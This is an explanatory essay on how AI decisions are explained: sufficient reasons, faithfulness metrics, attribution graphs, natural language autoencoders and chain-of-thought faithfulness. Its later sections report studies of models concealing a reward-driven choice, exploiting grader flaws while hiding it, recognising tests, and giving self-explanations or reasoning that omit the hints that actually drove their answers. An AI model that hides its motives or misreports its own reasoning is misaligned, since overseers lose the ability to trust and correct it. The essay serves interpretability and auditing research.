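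A result in their appendix suggests that the first limitation matters. They construct tasks where perfect performance requires an arbitrarily long description, but a model with a much shorter description comes arbitrarily close to perfect. In these tasks, one output is very slightly more likely, and another very slightly less likely, than the simpler model predicts. Specifying which output is more likely takes a long description, but ignoring the difference barely affects performance. The tasks are artificial, but they show that most of a description's length can go to details that hardly affect the results.

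Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. That assumption makes sense for an explanation of everything a chat model might write, but their theorem doesn't justify excusing a bank from explaining one refusal accurately.

### A perfect explanation would be the model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made a related argument without the mathematics in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). An explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation can therefore be wrong for some inputs. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, Rudin argues, people can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the model either. This is part of her case for models that people can read directly.

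Rao proves a formal version of the first step. An explanation that is shorter than the shortest complete description of a model must differ from the model on at least one input, since otherwise it would itself be a shorter complete description. But the explanation and the model might still agree on every form that a real applicant submits.

Rudin's argument works best against substitute models used as explanations, such as a short formula that imitates the network. Even a substitute that gives almost identical outputs may use different facts from the network. In Rudin's example, criminal history and age correlate with race, so a rule based on race can imitate a model that never uses it. "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then fit the predictions well but misdescribe the calculation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes this criticism of the news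 organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race mattered in the linear model ProPublica used to explain COMPAS, but that doesn't show it mattered in COMPAS itself.

The argument is much weaker against a sentence like "We would have approved you if you had reported no late payments." That sentence can be exactly true even though it is far from equal to the model and reveals almost nothing about how the network treats other people.

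### Idealisation

Some philosophers, including Will Fleisher, also defend simplified substitutes. They point out that scientists often explain things by idealisation, which means making assumptions they know to be false. Sarkar's example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model flowing water as a continuous fluid, although water consists of particles. These equations explain the pressure in a pipe better than a list of every molecule's position would. Similarly, "The model adds points for income and takes them off for late payments" might explain a bank's decisions well even if the network's calculation is far more complicated.

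Sarkar also gives the example of epicycles, which are small circles whose centres move around larger ones. For centuries, astronomers used them to predict the movements of the planets accurately. Their explanations satisfied people, but they rested on the false assumption that everything revolved around the earth. A simplified account of a network could also satisfy people while being wrong about how the network works.

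Physicists can ignore individual molecules when describing water in a pipe because they know roughly when molecules start to matter, such as in a very thin gas. A bank could similarly justify a simple explanation of its network by testing how often the explanation fails to match the network's decisions, and for which applicants. If most of the mismatches involve self-employed people, the bank shouldn't use the explanation to tell a self-employed applicant why they were refused, however accurate it is on average.

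Sarkar expects the problem to get worse as models grow. People can absorb only so much information, so an explanation of the same length has to leave out a larger share of a larger model. This applies to explanations of the whole model, but an individual refusal by a huge network may still depend on the same three late payments as a refusal by a small one.

### Finding a short reason

Even if a short, true explanation exists, the bank may be unable to find it. Researchers have studied this problem with sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts that settle a decision whatever else is on the form. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define them for a model M with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for the decision on form x if:

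M(x′) = M(x) for every form x′ that matches x on S

In one of their examples, a journal rejects a paper, regardless of its content, because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point.

A sufficient reason is enough on its own to keep a decision as it is, while a but-for cause is something that would reverse the decision if it were changed. Suppose a loan requires both a credit score over 700 and a balance over $3,000, and an applicant fails both tests. Either failure is a sufficient reason to refuse her, but the but-for cause is the two failures together, because she would have to fix both to get the loan. The lender could truthfully tell her, "We refused you because your balance is $2,500, and nothing else on your form could have changed that." This explanation is short, but it would mislead her if she took it to mean that a higher balance would get her the loan.

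The whole form is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for the smallest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes the preference for small reasons as a well-established principle. Sometimes no small reason exists. Suppose a model refuses an application whenever the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any single answer reverses the decision, so the only sufficient reason for a refusal is the whole form, even though the model as a whole has a very short explanation.

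The obvious way to find the smallest reason is to try every set of answers. With 30 questions, there are 142,506 sets of five answers. To check one set, the bank has to fill in the other 25 answers in every possible way, which takes about 34 million runs of the network. Checking all the sets of five would take almost 5 trillion runs, which might be feasible for a very small network. With 100 questions, checking a single set of five would take about 4 × 10²⁸ runs, which is impossible in practice.

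Cleverer methods avoid much of this work for some kinds of model. Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, perceptrons (which compare a single weighted sum with a threshold) and networks with hidden layers:

| Task | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that reverse a decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
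| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A method is "fast" if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method is fast for every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. For networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard because there are many candidates and even checking one is hard.

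An applicant who doubts the bank's reason can disprove it if she finds a single form that matches hers on the answers the bank cited but gets a different decision. The bank has no known comparable shortcut for proving that a true reason is true.

Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision can be hard even for a decision tree, although anyone can follow the tree's branches to the decision. If a further unproven assumption holds, finding the fewest changes that reverse a decision is harder for some neural networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with six.

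All these results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that a particular bank's network is hard to explain. If a few inputs dominate its decisions, a search might find a short sufficient reason quickly. But the bank can't promise that it will find one for every applicant.

### Measuring partial faithfulness

One way to relax the requirement is to accept reasons that nearly guarantee the decision. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes a measure that keeps the cited facts fixed, varies the rest and reports the share of forms that get the same decision. A full sufficient reason scores 100 per cent. If the bank cites three late payments and heavy debts, and the network refuses 98 per cent of the forms that contain both, the reason scores 98 per cent.

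Calculating the share exactly is also hard for networks. Barceló and colleagues show that, on standard assumptions, no fast method can always estimate the true count to within a given percentage of its value. But a bank doesn't need that much precision. By testing 1,000 random forms, it can usually estimate a share near 98 per cent to within about one percentage point.

The answer depends on how the bank chooses those forms. In the earlier example, the bank's records contain only renters with low incomes and homeowners with high ones, and its model uses only income. If the bank samples from its records, "because you rent" scores 100 per cent, since the model refuses every renter in them. If the bank chooses incomes independently of housing, half the renters have high incomes and are approved, so the score falls to 50 per cent.

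An explanation can also be partly faithful by being right for most people and wrong for a few. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f, and measures the smallest error that is possible for a given length:

ε(k) = smallest error of any g with a description of at most k bits

The smallest error possible within each length limit forms a curve, which also gives the shortest length that keeps the error below a chosen level. Raising the limit can never increase the smallest possible error. No general method can calculate the whole curve, but anyone can measure the length and error of a particular explanation, which shows that an explanation of that length can be at least that accurate.

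The error can be measured as an average or as a worst case. Suppose the rule "refuse anyone with two or more late payments" matches the network's decision for 94 applicants out of 100. Its average error is 0.06, but its worst-case error is 1, because it is wrong for the other six. A regulator who wants a general picture of the bank's lending may accept the average. But the rule is a false explanation for a refused applicant among the six, so the bank should check that it matches the network's decision for her before using it in her letter.

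*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats faithfulness as the internal coherence of a whole set of explanations. It also works out how many examples a tester needs to estimate that coherence without seeing inside the model. A regulator could apply the idea to a bank's refusal letters. If the bank tells one applicant that three late payments were enough for a refusal, it shouldn't be approving other applicants with three late payments.

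Another test is how well people could predict outcomes using only the explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from a model's explanations and compares its accuracy with the model's. The opaque model scored 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.900 for a readable model trained directly on the data. The predictors built from explanations came close to the opaque model on the datasets tested. The measure can also detect explanations that get the direction of an effect wrong. When the researchers read the wrong entry in an explanation's output, every effect was reversed and the score fell below that of always predicting the average. But brevity doesn't improve the score. The researchers note that a method that spread its information over forty features would score well and be useless in practice.

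## Turning a network's internal states into English

The engineer at the bank wants to know which internal steps led to a refusal. Attribution scores and sufficient reasons don't show these steps, because they describe only how the output depends on the form. He could print out every activation, but the numbers would be unlabeled. Researchers have several ways of putting such numbers into words. The oldest gives a short label to one component at a time, and the newest, from 2026, trains a language model to translate a whole activation into prose.

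### Labels for neurons and features

Suppose a neuron, or node, in a language model has high values whenever the text mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. Someone who read those texts might label it "Texas". In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this labelling for neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. As Šekrst and Geld describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a person or model reads the texts that most activate a component, such as a neuron, and writes down what they have in common. The label's score measures how well it predicts the component's activation on further text. "Texas" would score well if the neuron was active on a passage about Houston and inactive on one about Boston.

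Bills and colleagues warned that this score can't distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it. The neuron in the example might respond to Texas, to those three cities only, or to large cities in the southern United States. If the test passages mention no other southern cities, all three labels predict its activation equally well. The "Texas" label might then fail on a passage about Atlanta. The bank's records posed the same difficulty because renting and low income always occurred together.

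Single neurons are also hard to label because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons. The features overlap, and each neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a small number of fixed directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions, which stay the same for every input, and the a's are their strengths, most of which are zero for any one input. Training reduces the difference between the two sides and penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once. Suppose a layer has two neurons with values of 1.2 and 1.6, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation as 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), but the penalty favours using 2 times (0.6, 0.8) alone. That direction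 is an internal feature, and researchers can label it as they would a neuron.

Many of these features match something people can describe, but nothing in the training rewards this, so the labels have to come from somewhere else. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the blog of the feature-sharing site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) report that labels from a leading model can be expensive and that scoring them costs even more. The labels also depend on choices that researchers make largely by intuition, such as how to word the request and which data to show the labeller. Three years after Bills and colleagues automated labelling, a label is still best read as a guess about what a feature responds to.

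Even a correct label wouldn't explain an output. A "first-time buyer" feature could be active when the chat model recommends a fixed rate and still have no effect on the recommendation.

### Tracing an answer from Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs are meant to fill this gap by showing which features contributed to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used one in 2025 to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The question takes two steps, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test whether this feature influenced the answer, the researchers suppressed it and activated a "California" feature instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

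"It answered Austin because it had identified the state as Texas" is short, uses ordinary words, and is among the best-supported explanations of a language model. Swapping the Texas feature changed the answer, which would not have happened if the feature had played no part.

The graph describes Claude only indirectly, through a replacement model called a cross-layer transcoder, which the researchers trained to imitate Claude using components that people can inspect. They judged the imitation by whether its outputs matched Claude's. Šekrst and Geld raise the usual objection that the readable parts of a replacement may correspond to nothing in the original. They accept that the swap reduces this worry, because the researchers measured its effect in Claude itself, and a replacement that misrepresented Claude's computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the feature the researchers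 swapped still belonged to the replacement.

Graphs also take a lot of human effort for each prompt, and a chat model answers an enormous number of prompts every day. Summarizing a graph in English then leaves out part of what it shows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the graph, both numbers entered the calculation, and a feature for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had computed while reading the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92", from the tool. A natural summary, that Claude ignored the tool, leaves out the tool's contribution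 to the calculation.

In this case, a slightly longer sentence corrects the explanation: "It gave more weight to its own earlier answer than to the tool's." A graph with dozens of contributing features would be harder to explain accurately, because whoever explains it has to decide which features to leave out.

### Asking a second model to read the activations

Translating an activation straight into prose would be more convenient. The obvious way to build a translator is to train it on activations paired with correct descriptions, and activation oracles come close to this. An oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer. In one example, a user has asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the oracle has to describe how the assistant engages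 the user from an activation alone.

Researchers know the correct answers only for cases like these, where the surrounding text settles them, and have no list of correct descriptions for activations in general. Oracles may also guess from the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed the scores of oracles they had trained by as much as 10 per cent. When asked about a reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up, unrelated account of how to make a brand name memorable.

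Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026, work without being given correct descriptions. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. Both methods evaluate a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

An NLA has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser is a complete copy. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces the numbers that normally represent that token with the activation, and the verbaliser then writes a few short passages. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It takes only these passages as input and produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

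Training tries to make the rebuilt activation match the original:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, scaled to a length of 1, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from that description. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between h and R(z). Suppose a layer has only two neurons and h is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from another, the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80.

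The reconstructor can be trained in the ordinary way, but the verbaliser needs a different method because its weights affect the error only through the words it produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful outputs more likely. For their open models, the verbaliser generates a group of descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions with smaller errors get higher rewards. Training then raises the probability of the descriptions that scored better than the rest of the group.

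### How the text stays readable

Any text that the reconstructor can decode would satisfy the loss, even if it isn't English or has nothing to do with what the activation represents. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this partly with a warm start, a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. They give Claude Opus 4.5 texts that break off partway and ask which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the point where the text stops, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Claude receives only the text, not the activation, so its answers are educated guesses. The verbaliser gets its vocabulary and style from these guesses, and the style persists to the end of training.

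During reinforcement learning, a penalty stops the verbaliser from drifting too far from what it learned in the warm start. Leaving out a rescaling of the error, the reward is:

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after the warm start. The constant β sets the weight given to this divergence. If the verbaliser used to choose "rabbit" and "hare" with a probability of 0.5 each at some point in a sentence and now always chooses "rabbit", the divergence there is ln 2, or about 0.69. If its probabilities haven't changed, the divergence is 0.

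The warm start and the penalty make the text fluent. The penalty would keep a false description fluent too, so fluency is not evidence that the translation is accurate.

### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report the quality of an NLA as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, its FVE would be 0.7. In the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the warm start alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

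FVE is calculated by comparing lists of numbers, not by checking the statements in the descriptions, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of those statements are true. Each description covers the state at one token in a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network in the main evaluations, so steps that happen elsewhere may not appear in it. Even a perfect description of that state wouldn't show how the state affected the reply, which is what somebody who asks "why did it say that?" wants to know.

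### The rabbit and the mouse

Some of the evidence that NLA descriptions are related to the model's behaviour comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model finished it with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The descriptions mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues had found for an earlier Claude model.

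The researchers tested this by rewriting the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a difference Δ, which they added to the real activation at the line break:

h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The developers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 didn't change at all. The same replacement did work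 consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

A second experiment makes it less likely that these edits work in general just by making an added word more likely, as adding a "mouse" direction might do whatever the model had planned. The hidden instructions rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit hadn't added any word that belonged in the answer.

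Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld think a weaker reading fits equally well, in which the difference may carry the content of the edit into the model much as a new line in the prompt would. The experiment would then show that the state influences the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief. Their argument seems right. The effect is also fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers varied with small details of the prompt and the developers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. The explanation "It chose an even number because even numbers earned a reward" doesn't depend on any of this. It can be checked with an ordinary but-for test on the context, and removing the reward from the hidden instructions made the model give odd numbers every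 time.

### Replies in Russian

The most useful result so far may be a case in which the NLA provided a clue but the explanation came from elsewhere. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian, and the only obvious hint in the prompt was the word "vodka". But the NLA descriptions had referred to Russian before that word appeared, and when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

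The researchers looked at five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. Because the pattern was so persistent and had so little basis in the prompts, the researchers suspected the training data. They searched it and found examples in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

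"It answered in Russian because it had trained on translated prompts with untranslated replies" is a good plain-English answer to the training question. The main evidence for it is the faulty data, which anyone with access can inspect. Retraining the model without those examples would test it directly. The NLA helped the researchers work out where to look. An activation oracle probably would not have done the same, because researchers have to ask it a question, and nobody had thought to ask whether the model was treating the user as Russian.

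### How many of the claims are true

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements that nothing marks as false. The rabbit descriptions, for instance, quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. To measure the problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had another model check each claim about that text.

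| Kind of claim | Example, for a text about Korean history | Share that the text supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | It mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

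These figures cover only claims about the input, which a reader can check against the text. The purpose of an NLA is to explain what the model is doing with the input, and its claims about that may be more or less accurate. But because it gets three out of four checkable details wrong, we can't have much confidence in the claims we have no way to check.

### Starting from false descriptions

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, cite an experiment that tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. If it does, an NLA that starts out with false descriptions would have to stop producing them to score well. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement in the descriptions false, so a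 passage about a craft workshop in Amsterdam was paired with a description that placed the craft's origins in medieval Portugal.

After the warm start, the false version had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal version. After reinforcement learning, it had nearly caught up, at 0.68 against 0.70. Yet a judge model rated only 0.7 per cent of its claims true of the text, up from 0.08 per cent before reinforcement learning. In the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during the same stage.

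Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, the experimenters added a sentence to every warm-start description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. It disappeared within about the first 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up room without helping the reconstructor tell them apart. A false statement that varies with the input can be useful, because the reconstructor can learn which activations it goes with. This resembles subliminal learning, where a model picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. A simpler explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA whose warm start described only the end of each text reached 0.67.

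The experiment used one small and fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup. Its normal NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, so the drop from 21 to 7.6 per cent may not carry over to larger models. Yet the Opus NLA had the lower FVE, 0.61 against 0.70, so ranking the two by FVE would put the less truthful one first.

### Useful and mostly false

Newer work by Lek and colleagues repeats the finding on more models. They retrained NLAs for three open models from different families and tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A judge model split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. For the four released NLAs, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of claims. The highest figure, 92.6 per cent, was for Qwen2.5-7B, close to the warm-start experiment's result for the same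 model with a different judge.

The same descriptions were surprisingly informative. A model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6 per cent of the time, and correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the text's topic, tense and similar properties. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. Every name in the description was wrong, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", but a reader would still learn that the text gave somebody's real name.

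Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues found that both this rate and the number of writing faults rose as reconstruction improved in all three retrained NLAs. Differences in the models and judges could explain the disagreement. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the loss, which can give no credit for some true information. With activations scaled to a length of 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a given description is:

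smallest error = 2 − 2 × ‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, the average is (0, 0) and the error is 2. A true description that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is also (0, 0), so the error is still 2. The verbaliser earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

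Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. In the example, a noisy copy might leave it unclear whether the original was (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the word "horizontal" would show which it was. In all three models, a smaller share of claims was unsupported or contradicted than with the standard method (61 rather than 78 per cent for Gemma, and 72 rather than 84 per cent for Qwen), and the descriptions were about as useful. That is progress, but most of the claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues also caution that the new reward does not guarantee that claims are true or that the descriptions match the network's mechanism.

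### The right state, the wrong story

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes a reader's ability to identify which activation a description belongs to from the ability to tell a true account of that activation from a false one. He tested a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) by using its own reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate account, and the account whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation counted as the reader's choice.

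When the rival accounts came from other conversations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model create rivals by altering a single claim in the true account, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Against these, the true account won only 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. Rewording an account without changing its meaning made little difference, so a private code between the two parts of the NLA doesn't explain the result.

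The stand-in had advantages that no human reader has, since it had trained alongside the verbaliser and the test compared its output with the real activation. But the evidence comes from one NLA in a draft paper. A reader could also have checked all the false claims against the conversation, and the results may differ for claims about the model's own processing.

For those claims, Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The listed words identify the state, while the remark about bad news explains what it does. If the words alone are enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, deleting the explanation doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's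 social class, changes the score only if the new wording changes the rebuilt activation, so a false explanation can score as well as the true one.

There is some evidence that truth affects the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one related to the text hurt more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that claims improve the score by being close to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any explanation of what a state does.

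Their argument shows that a high score isn't enough to prove an explanation true. The explanations may still be true, and in the rhyming and tool cases other evidence supported them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, another 2026 paper, judges whether each claim is true of the activation, but not whether it describes what the model computes next.

### Reading for themes

Anthropic had conceded much of this in May. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its post for general readers, describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text" but warns that the descriptions can be wrong about the model's reasoning in ways that are hard to check. Anthropic's researchers read them for recurring themes, give little weight to single claims and try to confirm anything important by another method. An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes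 impractical once a conversation passes about ten thousand tokens.

Šekrst and Geld think the advice is sound but fails where people most want to use the tool, such as in finding out whether a model privately recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of this recognition on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The figures moved in the expected direction when researchers made test prompts more realistic or adjusted the model's activations. Some internal state evidently differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that responded only to artificial wording or an exam format would produce the same pattern, and there is no independent record of what the model "believed".

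Researchers can get round this by testing an NLA on a model whose hidden motive they already know. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its replies and to conceal that it was doing so, then had AI agents try to discover its motive. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. So the descriptions can reveal something true that is hard to find by other means, though most attempts failed. An auditor of a model in public use has no known answer to check the NLA against.

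Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains it, and mark the explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. The method used in the rhyme experiment can provide a test. Suppose the chat model has recommended a fixed rate, and the NLA's description of the state just before the word "fixed" includes "the company prefers fixed-rate loans". An engineer can change "fixed-rate" to "variable-rate" in the description and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two results are the same, the score gives no support to the claim about the company. If they differ, she can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the advice changes. She could also use the description as a clue, look in the hidden instructions for any line about fixed-rate loans, delete it and run the model again.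 This takes less work and tests the explanation that the customer would receive.

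## Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest way to get a plain-English explanation from a chat model is to ask for one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried this in a case where they could check the reply against the model's calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it had reached that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

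In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an attribution graph showed that the network had instead used two paths in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out that the total had to end in 5, because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found nothing that corresponded to carrying a 1.

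Anyone who follows Claude's account will get 95, because carrying the 1 is a sound way to add. The account therefore justifies the answer, but it does not describe how the network produced it. Anthropic suggests that this happens because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to do sums through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, so nothing required its explanations to match its method.

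The account is partly right, since the last digit did come from the 6 and the 9. Anthropic also concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. But other models don't seem to carry either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their total, much as people add hours on a clock. On a ten-hour clock, nine hours after 6 is 5.

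### Before the answer and after it

Claude wrote its account after "95", so the account can't have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so the network takes it as input when producing the answer. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those tokens might have changed the total.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affected the answer by editing the chain and letting the model continue from there. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the effect of these edits on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), removing steps tests whether the model needs the chain, while inserting an error tests whether the chain constrains what the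 model writes next.

How faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects its computation seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several studies suggest that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on one. Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude. When it calculated the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 appeared inside the network, as the written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one inside the network. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps leading to that answer.

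*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) concludes that a chain of thought is never the model's own reasoning, only text it generates after, alongside or partly through the real computation. That seems too strong when the model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, because those results are then part of the computation. They are still only part of it, since writing "6 + 9 = 15" may help the model produce 95 but doesn't show how the network got 15.

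### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence against these explanations comes from experiments in which researchers introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether the explanation includes it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, and either preceded them with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A) or added a suggested answer. The models shifted towards the favoured answer and produced reasoning that supported it but left out the pattern or the suggestion. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks.

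Atanasova and colleagues published two other tests the same year. In one, they inserted words that changed a model's prediction and checked whether its explanation mentioned them. In the other, they built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the model made the same prediction. For example, if a model's explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant made three late payments, it should also refuse an application that lists three late payments and little else.

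These experiments used models that are long out of date. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into exam-style questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

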